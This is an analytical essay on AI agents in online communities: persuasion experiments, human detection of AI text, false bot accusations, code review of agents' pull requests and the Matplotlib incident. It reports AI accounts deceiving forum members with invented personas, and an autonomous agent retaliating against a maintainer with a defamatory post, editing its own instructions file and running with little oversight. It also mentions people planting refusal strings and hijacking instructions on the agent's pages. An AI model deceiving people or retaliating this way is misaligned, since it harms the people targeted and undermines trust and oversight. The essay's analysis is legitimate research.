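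They randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. Language models wrote generic replies from the post alone. For personalised replies, another model first guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. Community-aligned replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The software generated 16 candidate replies for each post, and a language model chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the chosen reply for harmful content, and an account posted it, typically after about 15 minutes.

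| Kind of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-aligned | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human comments | 3% | 2% to 3% |

Guessing the author's background made no detectable difference. The replies modelled on the forum's successful comments did worst of the three kinds, so sounding like a member doesn't seem to explain the agents' success. However, these replies also came from a different mix of models.

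The human figure is easy to beat because it covers every direct reply to a post, including hurried ones, whereas each AI reply was chosen over 15 others before it was posted. The researchers partly answer this objection by comparing the agents with individual members. The personalised replies succeeded more often than 99% of regular commenters and 98% of those with many deltas already. More than half of the posts dropped out of the analysis, which is a harder problem. If posters who had awarded a delta were less likely to delete their posts, the AI success rates would look better than they were. The comparison with humans would then be fair only if the human figure left out deleted posts too.

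According to the abstract, no user raised the possibility that AI had written the comments. This is weaker evidence than asking people directly whether they suspected AI. The forum's rules aim to keep discussion civil, so a suspicious member may have kept quiet. But users still rewarded the accounts with more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's score for reputation.

Some of the accounts also invented personal histories. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among the personas. The experiment therefore can't show how much members were persuaded by the quality of an argument and how much by trust in whoever seemed to be making it. A member might change their mind about a law because a survivor describes being affected by it, but that testimony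 is worthless if nobody had the experience. To measure the personas' effect, the researchers would have had to post comparable arguments with and without them.

When the moderators made the experiment public, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. A university ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but the university called the risks minimal and declined to suppress the findings. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. The results never appeared in a journal, and the abstract dates from when the experiment was still running.

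### How often people notice

Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, did ask people what they suspected. They put 786 participants into online groups of three, which spent ten minutes discussing a task such as ranking items for survival in winter. In many groups, one or both of a participant's teammates were agents with ordinary names such as Kevin. Participants expected to work with other people and found out about the agents only at the end. After the discussion, they judged each teammate:

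| What the teammate was | Judged AI | Judged human | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (685 judgments) | 32% | 52% | 16% |
| Human (887 judgments) | 28% | 56% | 17% |

The gap between 32% and 28% could be due to chance. Participants called a teammate an AI 462 times and were wrong 53% of the time. Had they picked teammates at random, they would have been wrong 56% of the time. People who scored higher on a test of AI literacy did no better than the rest.

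Other recent research mostly agrees. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. Of 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two were clearly better than guessing. In the study most similar to online communities, 565 people judged whether social media accounts belonged to bots or humans, and did about as well as guessing. Ramos measured each study's precision by its number of judges, so very small studies were unlikely to count as clearly better than guessing. In one such study, two raters identified AI-written application essays with 97% and 99% accuracy, which suggests that some people do become good at this with a kind of text they know well.

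Yan, Jin and colleagues' participants also had no reason to be suspicious. Ramos's review includes a study in which people identified their conversation partner correctly 85% of the time if they knew it might be an AI, and 52% of the time if they didn't. Only 21 people took part, so the exact figures are unreliable, but it's plausible that people look harder when they have a reason to. Many forum members now know that agents take part in forums, but this general knowledge may help less than a warning about the conversation they are having.

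People often fail to tell AI writing from human writing, even when they know that some of it is fake. In *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), 203 people saw pairs of discussions, one copied from Reddit and the other written by a language model, and tried to pick the human one. They succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better against GPT-4o (66%) than against Llama 3 (56%), and both models are now old. Forum readers have a harder task, because they have no human version for comparison and don't know whether there is an agent to find.

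Agents do leave detectable traces, though. Yan, Jin and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on features of the conversations, such as word choice and timing. In groups with one agent, it identified the agent 95% of the time, even in groups that weren't in its training data. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) reports lower accuracy, 70% to 80%, for programs that classified social media replies. The 95% figure probably overstates how well such a program would work for a moderator, because all the agents in that study followed similar instructions and the program only had to pick out the one agent in each group.

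### Cues that mislead

People missed these traces partly because they looked for the wrong ones. In Yan, Jin and colleagues' study, participants who thought a teammate was an AI often cited quick replies or said that the teammate seemed to follow a script. They were less likely to suspect teammates who took longer to reply, but speed didn't reliably distinguish humans from agents in groups that included both. Participants were also less likely to suspect someone who wrote in a chatty style, although chattiness was one of the clearest signs of an agent. The researchers had instructed the agents to write casually, correct themselves and make occasional slips. Anyone who deploys an agent can do the same, so a style that people take for human soon stops being useful evidence.

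In 2023 Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman showed that people failed to recognise AI-written descriptions of a person partly because they used flawed rules of thumb, for instance about grammar. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner, 2026) tested whether training or personal knowledge would help. The study showed 252 people in Britain questions about either diabetes or back pain from a Reddit forum where verified medical professionals give advice. Each participant read three answers, some by the professionals and some by ChatGPT, and judged who had written them. Half had first practised on three other answers, with feedback and tips on spotting AI text. About half had the condition themselves or lived with someone who did.

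Neither the training nor the experience made a detectable difference. On average, participants got 1.42 out of three answers right for diabetes and 2.02 for back pain, while guessing would give 1.5. The researchers suggest that participants did worse on diabetes because it is more complex and less familiar. But they used only three questions on each condition, so the difference could just as well come from those particular answers. The training was very short, and a longer course might teach people more. The AI answers came from GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, and newer models would probably be harder to spot.

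Communities disagree about what AI writing looks like. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, surveyed 74 high school and university students in Vermont and examined 11,882 instances of Wikipedia editors tagging a page as AI-generated. More than 90% of the students thought they could recognize AI writing at least sometimes, but they differed on whether it is flowery or plain, and whether mistakes or a lack of them suggest AI. Students often took a neutral, unemotional tone as a sign of AI, whereas Wikipedia editors were suspicious of enthusiastic or promotional text.

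Morgenstern and colleagues attribute this to what each setting requires. An encyclopedia should be neutral but a chat between friends shouldn't, so people call whatever seems out of place AI. Morgenstern and colleagues don't assess how often these judgments are right. But if people do judge this way, they will also mistake humans who haven't learned the local manner for AI, most obviously newcomers. A formal, carefully structured first message to a casual project, for example, may make its sender look both new and like a machine.

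### Whether friendliness hides an agent

Yan, Jin and colleagues tested whether friendly agents are harder to spot by making some agents supportive and others contrarian. In groups with two humans and one agent, participants did no better than chance at spotting either kind. But they trusted supportive agents about as much as humans, rating them 5.57 and 5.47 on a scale from 1 to 7, while contrarian agents got 4.87.

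Comments from participants in Shulman and colleagues' study give some support to the idea that warmth also makes AI harder to detect. Among the comments on AI-written answers, 29 mentioned signs of emotion in the diabetes advice, where people were less accurate, and only one mentioned them in the back pain advice. One person found "a closeness and a certain intimacy" in the language. The study did not deliberately vary the warmth of the answers, so the comments show only that people sometimes take warmth as a sign of a human writer, not how much it changed their accuracy.

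Warmth can also give an agent away. Among the 58 participants in Bouleimen and colleagues' study who picked the human discussion at least 80% of the time, about half mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humour, and 14% mentioned excessive politeness. Agents do tend to be nicer than people. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) scored comments in online discussions for toxicity, or rude and hostile language. Human comments averaged 0.108 and AI comments between 0.028 and 0.035. Giving the agents personal backgrounds brought the length of their comments close to the human average but left most of the toxicity gap.

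An unusually kind comment is slightly more likely than an average one to come from an agent. Kindness is still a poor way to judge individual accounts, because wherever people write most of the comments, most kind comments would still come from people. A community that treated kindness as suspicious would be punishing its most considerate members.

### Why most accusations can be wrong

When humans far outnumber agents, even someone much better at spotting agents than the people in these experiments can accuse more humans than agents. In a community of 950 humans and 50 agents, a ratio of 19 to 1, a reader who catches 60% of the agents and wrongly flags 10% of the humans would catch 30 agents, miss 20, and accuse 95 humans. Of the 125 accounts accused, 76% would be human.

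The result depends heavily on how common agents are and how often the reader is wrong about humans:

| Agents among 1,000 accounts | Agents caught | Humans wrongly flagged | Share of accusations that hit a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60%, or 30 | 10%, or 95 | 76% |
| 50 | 60%, or 30 | 1%, or about 10 | 24% |
| 50 | 32%, or 16 | 28%, or 266 | 94% |
| 500 | 60%, or 300 | 10%, or 50 | 14% |

The third row uses the rates from Yan, Jin and colleagues' experiment and may be a pessimistic case. Participants could answer "not sure", but the researchers asked them about every teammate, whereas nobody asks forum members to judge each account they meet.

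In general, let b be the share of accounts that are agents, h the share of agents that a reader catches and f the share of humans the reader wrongly flags. An accusation is more likely to be right than wrong only if

h × b > f × (1 − b)

When 5% of accounts are agents, h must be more than 19 times f. A reader who catches 60% of agents can therefore flag no more than about 3% of humans.

A second opinion helps if it is independent. Suppose another reader with the same error rates checks all 1,000 accounts without knowing what the first one decided, and the community acts only when both agree. They will both flag the same 18 agents and about 10 humans, so roughly two thirds of the joint accusations are right. But if both readers are suspicious of formal prose, they will tend to flag the same formal humans, and the second opinion adds little. It adds nothing if the second reader defers to the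 first. Wikipedia's tags have moved somewhat toward deference. Morgenstern and colleagues found that in December 2025 roughly 80% of the reasons editors gave referred to some feature of the text. By September 2026 fewer than 20% did, and most referred to an outside authority, usually a noticeboard where editors coordinate the cleanup of AI text. The noticeboard may well be right about those pages, but a tag that only links to it doesn't add an independent judgment.

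An account's activity can be better evidence of whether it is an agent than its writing style. Very few people would open 103 pull requests in two weeks, as the Kai Gritun account did. Suppose 20% of agents and one in a thousand humans are at least that active. A moderator who checks only those accounts would then find ten agents and about one human. This catches fewer agents than judging by style, but it does far less harm to people.

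In the earlier example of the half-hour reply, explaining a decision to a newcomer was worthwhile if the chance that they were human was above 35%. An account that the reader in the first row flags as an agent still has a 76% chance of being human, so a maintainer who shares that reader's suspicion should usually write the explanation anyway.

### Bots among one's opponents

People who think agents are very common will accuse others of being agents more often. In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2023), researchers at Indiana University asked 964 Americans what share of social media accounts were bots. The average guess was 32%. Estimates for Twitter at the time were lower, ranging from 5% by the company to 20% by Elon Musk, who was trying to get out of buying it. A 2017 academic study had estimated that 9% to 15% of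 Twitter accounts were automated. The participants then labelled 20 Twitter profiles, half of them bots, and afterwards their average guess rose to 38%.

Before seeing the profiles, participants were fairly confident that they could recognise bots, but their confidence accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well they did. Afterwards they were less confident and more inclined to favour strict rules, and the share who wanted the strictest measures rose from 27% to 39%. Some of these changes may come from being asked again, because the study had no control group that answered the questions twice without seeing any profiles. The guess of 32% might be less of an overestimate today, at least on sites where agents have multiplied since 2023.

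Members are more likely to accuse some people of being bots than others. In *You are a Bot!*, Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023) collected more than nine million Twitter replies from 2007 to 2022 in which one user accused another of being a bot. Until 2016, accusers used "bot" in much the same way as words such as "software" and "script", and often aimed it at accounts that repeatedly posted the same thing. From 2017, they used it most like "troll", "idiot" and "moron". By 2021, 13 of the 20 largest groups of posts that drew accusations were about politics. In a sample of American users, most accusations were between people on opposite political sides, usually by someone on the left against someone on the right.

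Many of the accounts accused of being bots were probably human. The researchers used Botometer, a program that estimates how automated an account looks, to score 13,638 accounts that at least two people had accused. More scored as human than as bots. Since 2017, the number of people accusing an account has barely correlated with its score (0.08). Botometer makes many mistakes, so this doesn't prove that any particular accusation was false, but it suggests that a large number of accusations is poor evidence when the accusers are all angry about the same post.

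People may not sincerely believe what they are saying in these cases. In an earlier experiment that Assenmacher and colleagues describe, experienced Twitter users were more likely to take political opponents for bots, but participants in general weren't. The experimenters suspected that the experienced users had learned to use "bot" as an insult. But the belief can also be appealing. *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* (2026), a Ukrainian article on why people see bots where there are none, discusses a popular story that Ukrainian strikes on data centres had silenced Russia's fake accounts. Renée DiResta, a former research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, says in the article that the story feeds a comforting belief that one's political opponents aren't real.

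The effect on the accused is similar either way. A member whose argument gets the reply "nice try, bot" cannot answer it on the merits, and onlookers have a reason to ignore whatever that member says next.

### People accused of being machines

Some accusations of AI authorship are certainly false because the work is too old to contain text by a large language model. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of reviews on an online marketplace, found two such books that reviewers had described as AI-generated. The reviewers seem to have meant that the writing was generic or repetitive. Similarly, some students surveyed by Morgenstern and colleagues took the remark "this feels very chatgpt" as a rebuke for what the other person had said, not as a guess about who had written it.

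The same study of book reviews shows when suspicion deserves more weight. Several reviewers independently accused each of eight books, and for four of the books there was evidence of how they were made, such as an author who didn't seem to exist or AI-generated pictures. Such evidence is harder to confuse with dull prose.

False accusations of using AI affect some people more than others. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes a university professor who was wrongly accused of writing emails with AI. The professor attributed this to being autistic and said that other autistic people often had the same experience. An autistic student whose professor falsely accused her thought her "formulaic" style might resemble a machine's. These individual reports can't show how much more often autistic writers are falsely accused, but they fit the idea that readers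 flag writing that differs from the style they expect.

Using software to decide doesn't necessarily protect such people. Morgenstern and colleagues cite a test of 14 AI detectors, which were right about human-written texts 96% of the time, but only 76% of the time when the texts had been machine-translated into English. Contributors to international projects commonly write in their own language and translate the result. At those rates, they would be about six times as likely as native speakers to get a wrong result.

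The accused also find it hard to clear their names. If readers take both mistakes and the lack of them as signs of AI, a person can't escape suspicion by writing better or worse. They might show drafts, point to work from before language models existed, or rely on members who know them to vouch for them, but a beginner may have none of these.

### Doubt about everyone else

Suspicion can harm a community even if nobody makes an accusation. According to Shulman and colleagues' summary of a 2019 study by Jakesch and colleagues, people judging profiles in an online marketplace distrusted those they thought AI had written, but only when these appeared alongside human-written ones. A mixture gives readers a reason to sort people into two groups, and they do this from slight cues in the text. A person whose honest profile reads like a machine's then loses trust because other people used AI.

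Readers could come to doubt human writing wherever members can use AI to write. Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PEERPEN*, built a tool that helps volunteers in online mental health communities write or improve replies to people in distress. The 15 people who tried it liked its help in finding the right words. But they expected that if everybody had such a tool, readers would start to doubt replies written entirely by hand. The researchers call this "authorship spillover". The participants only predicted this effect, and nobody has measured it in such a community. If they are right, the loss would be serious, because people who write to a support forum want to know that another person took the trouble to answer.

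Disclosure labels might limit the damage if people believed that unlabeled accounts were human, and some communities may ask members to prove they are human. In the meantime, discovering one bot can make people doubt other accounts too. After the Zurich experiment became public, Gilbert, of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked on Bluesky whether members of r/ChangeMyView would still trust that they weren't arguing with bots. One reader commented below Retraction Watch's article that they change their mind online only when they sense a real person on the other side. If AI became common there, they wrote, "I at least would become unpersuadable". Human members with good arguments would then fail to persuade that reader too.

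## How communities treat agents they know to be agents

Suspicion does the most damage where members have to guess who is an agent, but agents' accounts are often labeled as automated or carry the name of a well-known coding tool. How people treat these agents is a useful test of the four views, since laboratory games can't show what people do when their own projects and reputations are at stake. The evidence comes mainly from Reddit and open-source software. It is harder to interpret than laboratory evidence because, outside a few experiments, researchers didn't randomly assign which work came from an agent.

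### Awards from a bot

Reddit users can give someone's post or comment an award, which appears as a small badge, and send a private message with it. Oda and colleagues found that recipients were more likely to write back to an apparent human than to a declared bot, and they also tested whether awards changed what people did next. They picked 2,442 posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users, in 12 forums on subjects such as personal finance, books and science, and randomly assigned each to one of nine conditions. They gave no award in one condition, and in the other eight they gave an award worth a dollar, from an account that opened its message with either "Hi, Reddit stranger" or "I'm a bot, beep boop". Each message gave one of four reasons for the award: the recipient's clear reasoning, empathy or moral integrity, or that the post had won a lottery.

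Most of the private replies were friendly thanks. The bot got too few replies for the researchers to compare its four reasons. The apparent human got fewer replies when the reason given was a lottery win than when it was praise for reasoning or integrity, so people cared about the reason as well as the sender.

This resembles the machine penalty, but it is hard to call it a mistake, because thanks may please a person but do nothing for a bot. The same automated procedure ran both accounts, so if anyone misplaced their courtesy, it was the people who thanked the account presented as human.

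The awards did not lead people to post more, whoever gave them. Recipients of the bot's lottery award posted less over the next 12 hours than people who had received nothing, and wrote fewer words. People whom the bot praised for their empathy went on to post more than those who won its lottery. They didn't seem to mind the bot's odd claim that it liked their "emotional tone". The researchers had expected a bot to have more influence when it cited logic or a random draw, which people associate with machines, than when it praised empathy or morals.

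The lottery result is weaker than it looks. The researchers had planned to adjust their statistical tests for the number of comparisons, but reported unadjusted results after finding mostly null or negative effects. They compared eight kinds of award with no award, so chance alone could easily produce one apparent effect. The drop in words had a p-value of 0.009, meaning that if the award had no effect, about 0.9% of experiments would show a difference at least this large. A standard correction for those eight comparisons would require a p-value below 0.00625, and the researchers made many other comparisons too.

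The lack of an effect may have more to do with awards than with bots. An earlier experiment, with anonymous awards and larger groups, had found that awards made people contribute more. Reddit suspended its award system in 2023 and later introduced a more commercial one. Halfway through the newer experiment, it also changed how it notified recipients, so many may not have read the message.

In 2016, Alessandro Murgia and colleagues reported on an experiment on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Their program answered questions about error messages from Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. It posed as a human in the first run. In the second, it worked the same way but said that it was a bot, and people received it less warmly. The runs took place one after the other, so something besides the label may have changed, and the program could do far less than today's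 agents. Still, a programmer who dismisses a correct answer because it came from a bot loses useful help.

### Mild comments on agents' code

Reviewers on GitHub decide whether to accept an agent's work, and they often comment on it publicly. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort review comments by emotion across 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects. Most comments were neutral, whether an agent or a person had written the code. Agents' pull requests drew a larger share of neutral and joyful comments, while people's drew more anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Huang and colleagues describe this as a more neutral or positive response to agents, although agents' work also drew more sadness.

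They then asked whether the agents' code was as good, and looked in particular at redundancy. Suppose a project already has a function that turns "3 Feb 2026" into a date, and a contributor adds a second one under another name. Both work, but if they share a bug, a maintainer may fix one and miss the other. To find such duplicates, the researchers turned each function into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the code does. They compared every new function f with every existing function g in the project and gave the pull request its highest score:

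redundancy = the largest value of cos(v(f), v(g))

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. If a pull request adds two functions whose closest matches score 0.2 and 0.9, it gets 0.9, the higher of the two. The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for humans.

Huang and colleagues suspect that agents' code looks so plausible that reviewers become less vigilant. Their study doesn't establish this, though it would be good evidence that people are too generous. The redundancy scores come from 617 pull requests to a single project, crewAI, while the comments come from all the projects. The researchers didn't check whether the pull requests that duplicated code were the ones that received pleasant comments. Using the highest score also counts against anyone who adds many functions, because each one is another chance of a close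 match. The model that judged emotion was trained on general English, so it may read technical phrases such as "kill the child process" as angry.

Tone is also a poor guide to what reviewers decide. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents, using a classifier trained on software discussions. Cursor's descriptions contained many polite phrases, but its pull requests drew the highest share of negative comments. Projects still merged 65% of them, the second-highest rate. GitHub Copilot's pull requests drew mostly neutral comments and had the lowest merge rate, 43%. The agents may have worked on different kinds of task, so these figures can't isolate the effect of politeness. But Watanabe and colleagues note that negative comments often concern presentation, and that a neutral comment on an unmerged request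 may only mean that the reviewer wasn't very engaged.

### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers who answer surveys sound much less relaxed. Most of those surveyed by Rahman and colleagues initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human ones, though 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted the AI-authored ones more. They also described different ways of checking the work:

| | Human-authored | AI-authored |
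|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Most often approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Most often approve once they have reasoned through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Ask the author or prompter to clarify difficult logic | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| Run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |

The respondents also ranked eight review activities by how much time they spend on each. For AI-authored work, running the code moved up from an average rank of 5.98 to 4.91, and writing feedback moved down from 5.25 to 6.06. So they report checking the work more and writing less feedback about it. This is close to what people who favour courtesy without trust recommend, though brief replies can be discourteous.

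If conduct counts for more than the label, reviewers who have seen many pull requests from agents should have adjusted their trust to what they saw. About half of the respondents had reviewed more than 40 such pull requests. Those with more experience showed a slightly smaller gap in trust between human and AI work, but the association was very weak (a correlation of −0.13), and other tests found no clear difference. Reviewers may still have learned from experience, because some may have found that agents' work often deserves less trust. The survey didn't independently measure the quality of that work. Reviewers may also be less strict in practice than they report, as the experiment by Singh and colleagues suggested.

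### Who reviews agents' work

Records on GitHub show how often reviewers leave any trace. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 agents' pull requests to projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks. They also compared agents' and humans' pull requests in projects that had both. As shares of all the pull requests in each group, their counts come to:

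| Recorded review | Agents' work, all projects | Agents' work, projects with both | Humans' work, projects with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By humans and agents | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| By humans only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |

In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the humans', as the last two columns show. Differences between projects therefore explain much of the first column, where about 84% of agents' pull requests have no recorded review by a person. Maintainers may also read a change and merge it without a comment, which leaves no record of a review.

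People's comments differed more clearly in content. On agents' pull requests, 26% of their comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on humans' pull requests. Duma and colleagues did not control for the size or difficulty of the changes, and their category for ordinary human review includes remarks as brief as "thanks", so the figures don't measure how carefully anybody read the code.

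### How suspicion and mild comments can coexist

The reviewers who leave comments may not be the suspicious ones. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* points out that many pull requests written by agents come from the account of a regular contributor to the project. That contributor asked for the change and may have read the code before submitting it, so an angry review is unlikely. When Rahman and colleagues asked about AI-authored work in general, some respondents may have pictured a submission from a stranger.

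Watanabe and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. Half of the OpenAI Codex pull requests that people merged or closed were resolved within about a minute. That is too little time to review a new pull request carefully, so either people read very little of the code or the developer had already checked it.

Instructions to AI tools can also make comments on agents' work look milder. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of ordinary review comments and 90% of instructions are neutral. With instructions making up 26% of the comments on agents' work and 2% of the comments on humans' work, about 68% of the comments on agents' work would be neutral, compared with about 61% for humans. This gap would appear even if reviewers were equally pleasant to agents and humans when discussing the code.

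A reviewer can also distrust an agent without being angry with it. Oda and colleagues cite an investment experiment in which people felt less gratitude, anger and guilt over a program's decisions than over a person's. If reviewers respond to agents the same way, their comments will contain less anger, although this doesn't explain the extra joy that Huang and colleagues found. Some suspicious reviewers may close a request without comment, so their distrust wouldn't show up in a study of tone.

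Suspicion also doesn't give maintainers more time. A maintainer with an hour to spare and 12 agents' pull requests to review may distrust all of them and read only three. The survey covers how reviewers would like to decide, so its results may differ from GitHub's records of what they actually reviewed.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving reviewers the same code under different labels, then recording their comments, reading time and the faults they find. A friendly review of an agent's bad code by someone who would have caught the fault in a person's work would be strong evidence that people are too generous, but none of these studies shows that.

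### The Matplotlib incident

In February 2026, one of these encounters became public in unusual detail. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, had found a way to make a small part of the library faster. According to a follow-up post on his website, The Shamblog, he spent longer describing the change and measuring its benefit than he would have spent making it. He did this to create a "good first issue", a task set aside for newcomers so that they can make a real contribution with little at risk while maintainers help them learn how the project works.

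On 10 February an account called crabby-rathbun submitted the change. The account belonged to an agent that blogged as MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents that act on their own. According to Rathbun's post *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), the agent first used a script to replace all 52 uses of one function across 20 files. The project's automated build failed almost immediately, because the replacement didn't work for every shape of data. The pull request, partially copied in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, describes a version limited to cases the agent called safe. It cites Shambaugh's measurements, in which the new code was 24% faster in one test and 36% faster in another. In the first test, the new code saved 8.8 millionths of a second per call, so a program would have to make about 114,000 calls to save one second.

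Shambaugh closed the pull request. He noted that the account's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that the task was for human contributors. Matplotlib's policy at the time required a person who could show they understood any new code.

The agent replied with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the accompanying comment, "Judge the code, not the coder." In the post, the agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice and claimed he felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom". In his first account of the incident, Shambaugh wrote that the agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, looked up personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. The agent included "Fight back" in a list of what it had learned, which it published in a second post.

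This task was valuable mainly for what a newcomer would learn from it. An agent that completes it takes the exercise away from a beginner and saves the maintainers almost no work. "Judge the code, not the coder," the simplest form of the view that conduct counts for more than being labeled an agent, therefore doesn't fit this task.

The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and depended too much on the type of computer, so they wouldn't have merged the change from anyone. One reader of Shambaugh's blog objected that a human newcomer would have wasted time on the task too. That is a fair criticism of the task, though, as another reader replied, a beginner could have learned from the feedback.

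The June 2026 version of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* likewise says that these tasks exist to bring in newcomers who may stay involved, so maintainers will close AI-generated pull requests for them. It also bars outside agents from opening any pull requests or commenting, but lets people use AI to understand the code or look for ideas. The Carpentries, which teaches computing skills, rejects AI-generated solutions to such tasks in its *Generative AI Contributions Policy* because AI tools can't contribute to the learning the tasks are for.

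### Grace, mockery and sabotage

Shambaugh replied courteously to the attack, on the pull request itself. He told the agent that he would extend it grace, explained why the project reserves some tasks for people, and said that whoever had deployed the agent was responsible for it. He added that such a personal attack would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he would hold off because the situation was new. He did not reopen the pull request. His response was very nearly what advocates of courtesy without trust recommend, and a long reply made more sense here than usual because many people were reading. The agent then posted an apology, but Willison found that it was still active on a number of other projects.

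Other people were less patient. Two commenters on The Shamblog said people had filled the agent's pages with a string of text that makes Anthropic's models refuse to respond. One of them also reported many attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions, and wrote that "it's the humans who are scaring me most here". Nobody seems to have counted these attempts. Both commenters believed that some of the text also stopped Shambaugh's own AI tools from reading the pages, though someone might defend the attempts as a way to stop an agent whose owner was ignoring it.

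Even an agent that took Shambaugh's side got a mixed reception. "Ember" commented below his second post, introducing itself as an OpenClaw agent whose human had posted the text. One person replied that nobody was reading its "AI generated slop". Another answered that they had read it and saw some value in doing so.

### The operator's account

The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement that Shambaugh published on The Shamblog, the operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could help with scientific software. They had told it to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about the work. They said they supervised it very little and, when it reported a comment on its work, usually replied with something like "you respond,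 dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported that people had reacted badly, the operator told it to "act more professional", but left it running for six days after the attack.

The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down if it was right, and not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

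Nobody can verify this version of events. Shambaugh thought there was a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was only pretending to be an agent. In favour of the first explanation, he pointed out that the account was active day and night for 59 hours, and that the attack, published eight hours in, took more research and writing than a person could have done in that time. This is good evidence that software did the work, but weaker evidence about who had the idea, because an operator could have sent a one-line instruction at any point. Willison also thought an OpenClaw agent might do this unprompted, but that an owner could easily prompt it to.

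The dispute over whether the operator ordered the attack matters less for judging how Shambaugh treated the agent. Either way, the operator had deployed the agent and could have stopped it, so a request to change its behaviour was reliable only if it reached them. Some of the criticism evidently reached them, since they passed on a mild version of it. But while they stayed anonymous, nobody in the community could hold them accountable.

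Shambaugh drew a contrast with the news site Ars Technica, which covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. Readers, who knew who was responsible, then posted more than 1,300 comments.

### Readers who saw the agent's post first

In his second post, Shambaugh wrote that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent. This generally happened where someone had linked directly to the agent's post instead of to his account or the full GitHub discussion. The figure is his own impression as the target of the attack, and he didn't publish a count. People who comment may also differ from those who only read. The direct links may have circulated mostly among people who already wanted projects to accept AI contributions, in which case they held their opinion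 before reading the agent's post.

Seeing the agent's post first still plausibly made a difference. Unlike members of r/ChangeMyView, these readers had no reason to mistake the writer for a human, because the post complained about the treatment of AI agents. But they didn't know the purpose of the task. The post's central claim, that Shambaugh had closed the pull request because an agent had submitted it, was true, and readers who clicked through to his short closing note would have seen it confirmed. The note also mentioned that the task was for human contributors, but someone unfamiliar with open source might not see why, and the agent had already offered his supposed insecurity as the motive.

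The post also told a familiar story, since maintainers do sometimes turn newcomers away unfairly. Readers are inclined to give the benefit of the doubt to a writer describing their own rejected work. The agent claimed that nothing had been wrong with its code. That may have been true of the final version, but readers would have had to find the agent's post from the day before to learn that the first version had failed.

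Most readers had little reason to check. By the earlier formula, checking a claim is worthwhile only if the harm from being wrong would outweigh the effort of checking. Reading the whole discussion might take 15 minutes, but if a reader wrongly thinks badly of Shambaugh, the harm falls on Shambaugh, not the reader. Reserving judgment would take no effort either, but people rarely post a comment to say that they have no opinion.

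Some people sympathised with the agent even below Shambaugh's own posts, which gave his side of the story. One wrote of such agents, "I actually consider them a victim." Another told him that an AI wouldn't have said anything bad about him if he had treated it more nicely. Reading the agent's post first therefore can't fully explain their sympathy. Shambaugh still thought it important to publish quickly, and spent hours writing his first account on the day he learned of the attack. He already knew how OpenClaw agents worked and had time to reply. A maintainer who found such a post a month later would be writing for readers who had already made up their minds.

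## How courtesy and reciprocity are used to manipulate people

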